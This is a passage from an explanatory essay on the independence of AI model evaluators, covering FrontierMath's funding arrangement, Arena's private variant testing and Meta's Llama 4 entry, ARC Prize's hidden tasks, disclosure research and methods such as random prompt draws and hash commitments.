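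Epoch's main technical safeguard was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, although it would still see the questions. A set this small can detect only heavy tuning. If a model solved 25% of the 250 problems that OpenAI knew in full, its score on the other 50 would have to be about 13 percentage points lower for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If inside knowledge accounted for only 5 of the model's 25 percentage points, the comparison would probably miss it.

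Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* concedes that OpenAI's exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models, even though there was no proof of cheating. The arrangement would therefore have hurt even a company that behaved perfectly, because it could no longer convince others that a good score was legitimate. For future benchmarks, Epoch AI promises to keep ownership, offer every company access on equal terms (by publishing the problems or charging a fee), and disclose its funding without being asked.

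Epoch also had its own interest, because a research group that has spent years on a benchmark wants people to use it. An announcement from a famous company is the quickest way to make that happen. FrontierMath did become a popular benchmark, and the contested o3 score probably helped.

### Arena's investors and customers

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office led the 2025 funding round that raised Arena's first $100 million. In January 2026, months after it started selling evaluations, Arena raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in several model developers, including OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, so the value of some of its investments depends on how models rank on a leaderboard it partly owns.

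Rules against fake votes don't resolve this kind of conflict, because the people who run a leaderboard also decide which models to list, how often each appears, when to retire old ones, which votes look automated, and whether to correct for long answers. Voters never see these decisions, and a company can make them in good faith and still lean slightly towards the customers it talks to every week. The best-known example is its policy on testing developers' unreleased variants.

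When Arena announced the company, it said the leaderboard would never favour or disadvantage any provider and would continue to reflect its community's votes. Nobody has shown that a customer's payment changed a score. To show that, an outsider would have to check the full record of votes and models shown to see whether paying customers ranked higher than the votes justified. Arena has published parts of that record, and readers have to take the company's word for the rest.

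### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to protect an evaluator's independence comes from Indian factories. In the state of Gujarat, plants that might pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly picked about half of them for the new rules, which changed several things together:

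- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no plant could pay less for bad news.
- Independent engineers went back to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers also sent engineers to these plants to measure how much they actually polluted.

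Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but re-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. In response, plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely plants differ from one another), with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

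Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully where the plant didn't pay them, which makes it hard to blame a few dishonest individuals. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks together.

If a random draw decided who receives the next model, the launch-day reviewer from the start of this section would no longer lose 60,000 readers by writing a harsh review, and the developer couldn't fill the list with its admirers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could draw reviewers from a pool of competent ones. This would work without paying Willison, since he mostly needs an account to use the model.

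Gujarat's scheme would be hard to copy for AI reviews because the law required its plants to be audited, and the regulator could punish a plant that failed. An AI developer can decline to join, or join and still give its favourite bloggers access before the reviewers in the pool. There are also only a handful of leading developers, compared with hundreds of factories in Gujarat, so any reviewer in the pool would deal with the same companies repeatedly.

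Re-checks are the easiest part to copy because anyone can do them without permission once the model is public. If a reviewer publishes 20 results with the exact prompts and settings, five of them are wrong, and someone else repeats four at random, the chance of catching at least one error is about 72%. Models vary from one attempt to the next, so a repeated test won't match as closely as a second reading from a chimney. A verdict such as "my new favourite" can't be re-tested at all, so re-checking does much more to keep a reviewer's facts accurate than to restrain their enthusiasm.

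### Why disclosure can backfire

Nearly every reviewer and organisation discussed here relies on disclosure, which takes little effort and gives readers information they would want. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure also leads people to better conclusions.

In one experiment, volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine it closely and then sent each estimator a suggestion. In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimators learned about that incentive.

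Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were worse than those of estimators who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Some exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected estimators to apply. Others may have felt free to push harder once they had given a warning. Estimators who learned that the advice was biased still didn't know by how much. A reader who sees 8 out of 10 beside a note that the reviewer had free access has the same problem, since the right correction might be two points or none.

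In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found more support for both their explanations. They also found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice. Readers can often make that comparison for AI models within days, once reviewers without early access publish.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) stated the result of their experiment in their title, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people sometimes follow advice more readily after a disclosure, even though they trust it less, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure to comply eased when people could decide in private. Blog readers nearly always can, so this problem should matter little to them.

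A more hopeful finding, from Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), may fit AI reviewers best. When advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. A reviewer can't easily turn down early access and still publish on launch day, but can refuse fees, travel and a place in the launch video. Willison's public list includes only one payment from a model developer, and having to list any others publicly is a good reason not to accept them.

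The coin-jar advisers were anonymous strangers who met once for small stakes, whereas a reviewer faces the same readers every week and can lose them. Concern for reputation probably makes reviewers feel less free to be biased after disclosing a conflict of interest. It does less to help readers estimate the size of the bias, which the reviewer may not know either.

### Rules for organisations that test models

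Professional evaluators have gone further than bloggers in refusing money. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what the most capable models can do, doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations and is funded mainly by donations. It does accept free access to models and free computing credits. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates, but a developer can still decide whether METR gets early access to its next model, and for how long.

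The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It binds only those who adopt it, but a small organisation can cite it when a contract would let the developer block publication, as part of Epoch's contract did.

The rules for AI are also less strict than Gujarat's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model for catastrophic risks, but they may report that none did. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to bring in independent external evaluators for the models that pose the greatest risks, with exceptions that include developers who search and find nobody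 suitable. In both cases the developer still picks the evaluator. Both also concern dangerous risks, so neither protects a reviewer who tests how well a model does ordinary work such as spreadsheets.

In 2026, developers pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, which could greatly improve access. These evaluators might see discarded versions of a model and unpublished tests, which bloggers given a week's preview don't see. But they would also work alongside the people they are judging and depend on the company for access to its systems. The Gujarat results suggest checking who selects and pays these evaluators, and whether anyone else can repeat their measurements. If the developer both selects and pays them, the arrangement has the same weakness as the one in Gujarat under which auditors found 7% of plants over the limit.

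## Choosing which prompts to publish and which to keep back

Even a reviewer with no conflict of interest has to decide how much of the test to publish. Publishing the prompt lets anyone repeat the test, compare a new result with one from two years ago, or point out a mistake. FutureHouse could find the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. But developers can read a public prompt too, and the programs that gather web pages for training data will copy it even if nobody intends to cheat.

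Developers can't easily tune a model to a prompt while it stays secret, but readers then have to trust the evaluator about what the prompt was, whether it was fair and how well the model answered. When a reviewer reports that a new model failed a private coding test, nobody else can tell whether the model did badly or the test was flawed.

### Content and design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private. The design is an explanation of which ability the benchmark is meant to measure, with evidence that the scores reflect it. The content is whatever produces the score: the prompts, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the results into one number.

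One model for deciding what to publish is the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. A university can therefore judge whether the score is useful without seeing the questions. NIST, the US standards institute, tests face-recognition software on pictures that it withholds from the companies that make the software, and publishes its methods and detailed reports of the errors. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so outsiders can check its results, but developers can also train on its questions.

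Willison's pelican benchmark has a public prompt but almost no design. To give it one, he would have to say what a good drawing shows about a model and then test that claim. He has noticed that the better pelicans mostly came from the more useful models, but he still calls the benchmark "deeply unscientific" (Willison, 2026).

The recommendation is least convincing for scoring formulas. Truong and colleagues count Arena's public rating formula as content and warn that developers can optimise for it. But developers mainly exploit voters' tastes, which they could study just as well if the formula were secret. Hiding it would also remove one of the few outside checks on Arena, because people could no longer recalculate the ranking from the published votes.

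Truong and colleagues argue from five case studies and a review of economic theory, without an experiment. Not all of the theory favours secrecy. They cite work by Ghalme and colleagues (2021) in which hiding a decision rule makes the decisions less accurate, particularly when the person who sets the rule doesn't know what others believe about it. They also cite Bechavod and colleagues (2022), who studied people pooling what they know about a hidden rule and found that some groups learn more than others. Similarly, a laboratory that submits ten models to the same secret test will probably learn more about it than one that submits a single model.

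### When the evaluator also sells training data

Some companies that run private tests also do business with the developers they judge. With FrontierMath, the developer owned most of the test. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) worry about evaluators that sell training data. Their main example is Scale AI, which pays people to write and grade such data and also runs SEAL, a set of leaderboards with unpublished prompts. Scale AI's customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it evaluated. Since the prompts are secret, outsiders can't check whether they resemble the data Scale AI sold.

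Bansal and Maini also wanted to know whether such a company could produce biased rankings while acting in good faith. If the same annotators (the people who write and grade answers) work on both sides of the business, a customer's model may learn their style and then please them as judges. The two researchers simulated this with a pair of imaginary companies:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the annotators at one company, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played those at the other. The two had nearly equal scores on Arena.
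2. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions.
3. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (model A) and another on Claude's (model B).
4. Both models answered 805 new requests, and each simulated annotator picked the better answer to each.

GPT-4o preferred model A by 407 votes to 396, while Claude preferred model B by 489 to 314. When Bansal and Maini converted these votes into Elo scores, A led by 1003 to 996 with GPT-4o as the judge, and B led by 1040 to 959 with Claude. Changing the judge moved each model's score by 44 points and reversed their order.

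Model A won 50.7% of GPT-4o's votes and 39.1% of Claude's, a difference too large to put down to luck in about 800 comparisons. The experiment had no neutral judge, so it is harder to tell how biased each one was. If the two models were equally good, GPT-4o was nearly fair and Claude was strongly biased. If model B deserved about 55% of the votes, both judges favored their own model by a similar amount.

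The simulation's main limit is that it has no human annotators. AI models may favour writing like their own more than people do, and a real company employs many people with different tastes, though it may train them all to follow the same guidelines. Bansal and Maini also say they did not see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings. Their experiment gives a good reason to ask whether an evaluator sells training data, but a poor estimate of how much those sales would shift a real ranking. They recommend separating evaluation from the sale of training data, or at least disclosing the financial ties.

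### A mixed procedure

A reviewer who works alone can use a public prompt for continuity and secret prompts as a check on it:

1. Give every new model the same public prompt, such as the pelican.
2. Write a pool of variations that need the same skills, and keep it secret.
3. After a model's release, draw a few prompts from the pool at random.
4. Run them on the new model and, on the same day, on a few older ones.
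5. Publish the prompts with all the outputs, and retire those prompts from the pool.

The pool of prompts doesn't take long to write. For a study of the pelican test, Dylan Castillo made 48 by combining eight animals with six vehicles.

Drawing after release means that the developer has finished training the model before anyone knows which prompts will count. Suppose it has guessed 12 of the 48 and tuned the model to them. Each draw then has a 12/48, or 1/4, chance of landing on a tuned prompt, and the chance that five independent draws all do so is

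(1/4)^5 = 1/1,024

or about once in 1,000. If the reviewer never draws the same prompt twice, it is about once in 2,200.

The developer can still gain something, because on average 1.25 of the five prompts will be tuned. If tuning adds 20 points out of 100 to a drawing's mark, it raises the expected average by 5 points, compared with 20 points on a single known prompt. The random draw protects less as the developer tunes more of the pool. With 36 of the 48 prompts tuned, all five drawn prompts would be tuned 24% of the time.

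The fourth step is necessary because some prompts are harder than others. A walrus on a scooter may be easier to draw than a giraffe in a canoe, so a model can look better than its predecessor just because its prompt was easier. Running both models on the same prompts removes that problem while the older model is available. Developers eventually withdraw old models, and after that only the public prompt allows a comparison with them.

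Retiring prompts also uses up the pool. At five prompts per release, a pool of 48 lasts nine releases, which is less than two months at the pace Willison counted in early 2025. A reviewer can make the pool last longer by using one draw for all the models released in the same week, or by saving the full procedure for important releases.

### Proving that the prompt came first

Random draws protect readers against a developer, but a dishonest reviewer could still see what a model does well, write a prompt to suit it and claim to have drawn it. A cryptographic hash makes this cheating detectable.

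A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the text. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" produces 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence produces a completely different string, beginning ef537f25. Nobody has found two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

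Suppose a reviewer writes "Generate an SVG of a walrus riding a scooter" on 1 March and publishes only its hash. A developer releases a new model on 10 March, and the reviewer tests it, then publishes the prompt with the model's drawing. Any reader can hash the prompt with a free tool and compare the result with the hash published on 1 March. If they match, the reviewer must have had the prompt before the release.

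This simple version can fail if the developer guesses that the prompt involves an animal and a vehicle. A thousand animals and a thousand vehicles make a million combinations, which a laptop can hash in seconds to find the one that matches. The reviewer should therefore add random text to the prompt before hashing it. Even 32 random letters and digits have more than 10^49 possible values, far too many to try. The reviewer keeps this text secret until publishing the prompt, and does not send it to the model.

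A reviewer with a pool of 48 prompts can number them from 0 to 47, add different random text to each, and publish a separate hash for each one. A later number that the reviewer can't control, such as a lottery result, then determines which prompt to use. If the lottery number is 731,902, dividing by 48 leaves a remainder of 46, so the reviewer must use prompt 46. Readers can check that prompt against its hash while the others remain secret.

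The hash shows only that the text existed when the reviewer published the hash, so the reviewer should publish it somewhere with a date they can't alter, such as an email newsletter that thousands of people keep copies of. Even then, the reviewer could have filled the pool with prompts that suit a favourite developer, or sent that developer the list in private. A matching hash also doesn't show that the published drawing was the model's first attempt.

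### Prompts that developers see anyway

Most leading models run on computers that the developer controls or rents, so a reviewer has to send prompts to those computers to test them. Truong and colleagues contrast this with human exams, where a student leaves remembering only a few questions. A developer receives the full text of every prompt and can store it. If a reviewer gives a secret prompt to one Gemini model and then to its successor six months later, Google will have received the prompt before releasing the second model.

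Many developers promise not to train on what business customers send them, but outsiders can rarely check whether they keep that promise. A reviewer with early access should save the secret prompts until release day, because using them during the preview gives them to the developer weeks early. Asking another company's model to judge the answers reveals the test to that company as well. The reviewer can avoid sending the prompts to any company by running an open-weight model on their own machine, as Willison did with Alibaba's.

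Published results also reach developers, whose web crawlers collect drawings along with their captions. Steve Cosman has jokingly tried to pollute this training data with a public collection of "pelicans riding bicycles" in which picture number 1 is a bear on a snowboard. *Contributing*, the rules of the Pelicans Riding Bicycles Enthusiasts Club (PRBEC), continues the joke by excluding cormorants and pelicans on unicycles. Willison (2026) approved of the attempt and admitted that most of the drawings he had published would pollute the data too.

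Crawlers copy false captions along with true ones, so a developer that trains on scraped pictures of pelicans without looking at them may make its model worse at drawing pelicans. One small collection probably has little effect, though, and a developer deliberately tuning to the test would look at the pictures first.

### ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, has a detailed policy for tests that have to pass through developers' services. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a model has to work out the rule behind a grid pattern from examples. The third is a set of small games whose rules the model must discover by playing.

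For the second version of the benchmark, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. Anyone can practise on the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks, which it calls semi-private because it accepts that they may gradually leak. The private tasks, which only a few trusted parties can see, determine the final scores in its competition. When ARC Prize introduced its verified scores, it explained that it recognises only results from hidden tasks as official.

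ARC Prize requires every company whose model it tests to agree not to keep the semi-private tasks. It leaves web search off during tests because a search could leak a task to the web. Donors, who include AI laboratories, get no access to the hidden tasks. Commercial services must earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for the main leaderboard. ARC Prize reasons that a company with so many paying customers is under pressure to make its models generally useful, so it has less reason to tune them narrowly to ARC Prize's puzzles.

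An outsider can't confirm that a company has deleted the tasks, so the agreements deter breaches mainly through the consequences of getting caught. ARC Prize says it would remove the affected results, publicly announce the removal and possibly ban the company for good.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on terms that made such an agreement impossible. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, the company stored prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run safety checks, and for up to two years if it flagged a policy violation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in The Batch, reported that ARC Prize declined to run its official tests rather than hand over its hidden tasks, and that some other evaluators also held back their private prompts. As a result, readers had no official ARC Prize score for a leading model for a time. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on the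 first version of the test and 89.2% on the second, but gives no score for the third.

ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. In the first version, models usually do better on the public tasks, which are easier and which developers can train on. If the gap narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. But the gap also has to narrow as models approach a perfect score. A model that scores 98.5% on the semi-private tasks can do at most 1.5 points better on the public ones, so the comparison is of little use for the strongest models. In the third version, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak could widen the gap instead.

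The other main defence is to release a new version about once a year, but a version can become too easy for leading models much sooner. The best score on the third version in ARC Prize's results was 7.78% on 9 July 2026 and 99.95% on 2 September. ARC Prize uses two harnesses for this version, so the figures may not be directly comparable. Such a rise means that ARC Prize may need a replacement well before the year is up even if all the tasks are still secret, though it isn't evidence that any have leaked.

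### Tuning to a whole family of prompts

The 1 in 1,000 chance in the earlier example assumes that the developer tuned its model to particular prompts. But a developer that knows a reviewer likes animals on vehicles could train a model on thousands of such drawings without seeing the list. That would cover nearly every prompt in the pool, so neither secrecy nor a random draw would offer much protection. As with Google's work on SVG drawing, the model would really improve at these drawings, but that wouldn't be evidence of general ability.

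Something like this may have happened with ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, nearly four times the previous record. ARC Prize credited better reasoning for the gain. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones.

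Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, gives this suggestion some support. Opus 5 improved much less over the earlier Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same type, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used, and two games are not much evidence.

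A reviewer can respond by adding prompts from outside the family, which also follows from the theory of randomising. After several rounds of animals on vehicles, the next secret prompt might ask for a labelled diagram of a bicycle brake or a seating plan for a wedding. But a poor result is harder to interpret the further the prompt is from the original, because a model can be good at drawing pelicans and bad at seating plans even if no one tuned it to draw pelicans.

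## Testing the released model and counting every attempt

Secret prompts don't help if the developer enters a different model from the one it releases, or enters ten and publishes the best result. The published score can still be true, in that some model earned it under some conditions. Suppose ten people each toss a fair coin 20 times. They will average about ten heads each, but the luckiest will typically get 13 or 14. If only that person reports a result, the coin will look biased even though the report is accurate.

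AI models' scores vary partly by luck and partly because the versions a developer tries actually differ. Readers need to know which model, settings and attempt produced a score, and how many others the developer or reviewer left out.

### Llama 4 on Arena

Meta announced its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Ahmed Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote in a statement quoted on Willison's blog that an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena. The technology writer Malik (2025) reported in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI* that this score put it in second place. He pointed out that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that the public could get only a different one.

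Meta had disclosed part of this by calling the version experimental and saying it was optimised for conversation. But in a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what it expected from developers, and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles (contests between two anonymous answers), promised to test the version that people could download, and said it was updating its rules.

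The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the version Meta had entered in the battles gave longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. When Arena tested the downloadable Maverick, it ranked 32nd, below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. A Meta spokesperson said that the company often tried several variants.

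Voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, so its score was real. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of that score got the released version, which ranked 32nd. The two ranks don't show which version was better at real work, since a chatty style can win votes without improving the content.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If one variant scored 80 in programming and 60 in writing, and another scored 60 and 80, a developer could publish 80 for both even though no single model had achieved both scores. The Arena entry fits LeCun's account, but his remark is weaker evidence about the other benchmarks because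 he was starting his own company and was openly critical of Meta.

### Twenty-seven variants

Later in April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta's entry was an extreme case of something Arena routinely allowed. They had data on about two million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of them worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they said that the company's experience there had prompted the study. The paper later appeared in the programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, with an abstract that refers to "one provider" instead of Meta.

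Arena's public records left out battles with unreleased models. To find these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

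A model's answers about its origin are imperfect evidence. Some of Arena's own experimental models gave their name as ChatGPT, and one company's model could name Meta as its maker because the company had built it on Llama. The researchers attributed a few of the variants to Meta based on only one or two answers, but others identified themselves dozens of times. Arena's reply did not dispute the count.

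Singh and colleagues then simulated what a developer gains by testing many variants and publishing the best. They gave the variants an average true score of 1200, let them differ at random, and recorded the highest score as the number of variants grew. They report in a summary that ten variants add about 100 points to the best score, but in the main text and an appendix that 20 variants add about 50. These results are inconsistent because the first would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. The larger gain may be left over from an earlier draft.

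In March 2025, the researchers also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena itself, without disclosing that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The trial showed that luck can move a model several places, as the margins of error already implied.

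Their other pair was two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them. If this were the only pair the researchers had compared, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 3% of the time. But by Arena's count, Cohere tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, and readers would need all nine scores to know how unusual a 38-point difference was.

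Private testing also gives developers training data, because a developer that answers visitors' questions through its own servers can keep those questions. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, they collected more than three times as large a share of the prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, barely changed, going from 66.5% to 65.9%. This is the pattern you would expect from tuning to the test, although ArenaHard is only a stand-in for Arena's voters.

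### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed some of the recommendations and rejected most of the findings. It objected mainly to the simulation, arguing that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed, and that they had not taken this assumption from LMArena's data. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real battles, a developer testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and new votes would then reduce that gain towards zero.

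Arena argued that any larger gain had to come from a better model. It also argued that helping developers find their best variant was a benchmark's job, and that this benefited both developers and the public. In a statement on X, reported by The Decoder, it added that it was good if testing and data helped models suit millions of people's preferences.

Its other objections were narrower:

- The scores of the two identical Aya models had overlapping margins of error, so they were consistent with each other.
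- Any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for. Larger laboratories submitted more because they built more, and Cohere had tested two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.
- Its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, so there was no secret rule.
- ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so a gain there does not prove a gain with human voters.
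- Open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's statistics, not 8.8%.

Arena was right about the identical models and about ArenaHard. It was only partly right about secrecy, because in the same reply it promised that a future policy would explicitly state that developers could test several variants. Its figure for Cohere probably included models that the researchers had submitted for their trial, since they say that Cohere had tested none privately before the trial.

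The disagreement about open models is mostly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues estimate that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and 29.7% to models that release their weights under more restrictive terms. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

### How much of the gain is luck

In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note on the disputed simulation, Arena gave a formula for the advantage that comes from picking the luckiest of several identical variants. It combines a constant with the number of battles n and the logarithm of the number of variants M, so the advantage grows slowly as a developer adds variants and shrinks as votes accumulate. Arena put n at 3,000 or more and M at 50 or fewer, and called the result tiny. Singh and colleagues give a version with the numbers filled in:

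gain from chance = (347 / √n) × √(2 ln M)

Here 347 / √n is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, for a model that meets evenly matched opponents. With 3,000 votes it is 6.3 points, and testing 50 variants gives a gain of 18 points. The square-root term on the right somewhat overstates the average gain. For 50 variants, the exact multiplier is 2.25 rather than 2.80, which gives 14 points. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are therefore quite close, at 11 to 18 points in the same situation.

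Recent scores show how much this matters. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published Arena's table for 23–29 November 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place at 1527, give or take 10 points, after 4,255 votes. If the margin is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 5. The best of ten identical variants scores on average 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so testing ten would add

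1.54 × 5 ≈ 8 points

Carbon led the next model, Google's own Gemini 4 Argon, by 7 points. Choosing a variant that scored well by chance could therefore decide first place, though outsiders don't know how many Carbon variants Google tested or how many of the votes came before the model's release.

Now suppose that the ten variants really differ, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 50 points. The measured scores then vary for two reasons, and the best one exceeds the average by

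1.54 × √(50² + 5²) ≈ 77 points

Less than one of those 77 points is luck. The rest is a real difference in how much voters like the variants, which more votes will not remove:

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Gain, ten identical variants | Gain, ten variants that differ by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 | 5 | 8 | 77 |
| 17,200 | 2.5 | 4 | 77 |
| 430,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 77 |

The 50 points are an assumption. Cohere's two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest a figure nearer 25, which would give a gain of about 39, but one pair is very little evidence. Arena could settle the question by publishing the scores of variants that developers withdrew.

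### When choosing the best variant misleads

If the developer releases the variant that won, the 77 points are good news for a buyer who wants a model whose answers people like. The buyer gets the better model, and Arena is right that its testing helped.

The score misleads when the developer releases a different model from the one voters saw, as Meta did. It can also mislead when the developer releases the same model. Suppose that only a third of the variants' advantage in votes comes from better work, and the rest comes from a friendlier tone or neater lists. The winner then scores 77 points above the average variant, but only about 26 of those points reflect better work. Picking from more variants widens this gap, because only a third of each further gain in score reflects better work.

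Testing several variants can also distort comparisons between developers. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models ranked above a stronger one when the weaker family's developer tested several variants and the stronger family's developer submitted only one. A buyer choosing between the two released models could still trust the ranking as a measure of voters' tastes, but an investor would be wrong to conclude from it that the weaker family's developer builds better models.

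Willison asked for a footnote beside the top model giving the number of variants its developer had tested and all their scores. If 20 unreleased variants had scored nearly as well as the winner, he would conclude that the developer had a strong family of models. If the winner had scored far above the rest, he would suspect that the developer had mainly been looking for what voters like. Arena first responded that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. This disappointed Willison because a developer could still test dozens of variants and hide the others.

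### Arena's rules since the dispute

By September 2025, Arena had added a rule to its policy that explicitly allowed every developer to test several variants before release, within the limits of Arena's system (LMArena, 2025). That month Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also announced a "preliminary" label for any model that a developer had first tested anonymously. The label stays until the model has received enough votes after its release. Arena had originally promised a label only for models whose developers tested more than ten variants at once, to be removed after 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

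How much the new votes help depends on whether Arena keeps the old ones. Suppose a developer tests ten identical variants with 3,000 votes each, and the winner's score starts about 10 points too high. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old 3,000, the score is still about 6 points too high on average. Getting the error below 1 point would take about 27,000 new votes. Gemini 4 Argon, which joined the leaderboard on 30 September 2026, took about two months to collect 28,856 votes. If Arena discards the old votes, the selection error disappears at once, but the smaller sample makes the score noisier.

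The policy doesn't make clear which of these Arena does. Arena has discarded early votes at least once. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog.

Arena also tightened its rules on which models may appear on the site. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer can show a model shortly before its general release if it confirms in writing that the public will get an identical one. The developer must release the model within two weeks and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If Arena finds that the released model differs, it removes the entry until it can retest the model.

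These rules deal with what went wrong in Meta's case, but they depend on somebody noticing a swap. With 1,000 votes before release and 1,000 after it, a change has to be about 30 points to stand out from chance. A customised chat model may well differ from the ordinary one by more than that, but a slightly cheaper version of the same model may not.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in late October 2026, keeps the same arrangement for private tests. Arena gives each variant a code name, collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws it sooner, and sends the developer the results and the conversations. The developer can therefore hide a bad result before release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, the developer cannot stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

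Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the scores of all variants and cap their number, for example at three per developer at a time. The October policy has neither rule. Arena did act on some of their other complaints. They found that 205 of the 243 public models hardly appeared in battles any more, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Arena now publishes a list of the models it retires. It also shows most public models about equally often, whereas its September 2025 policy favoured those with high scores.

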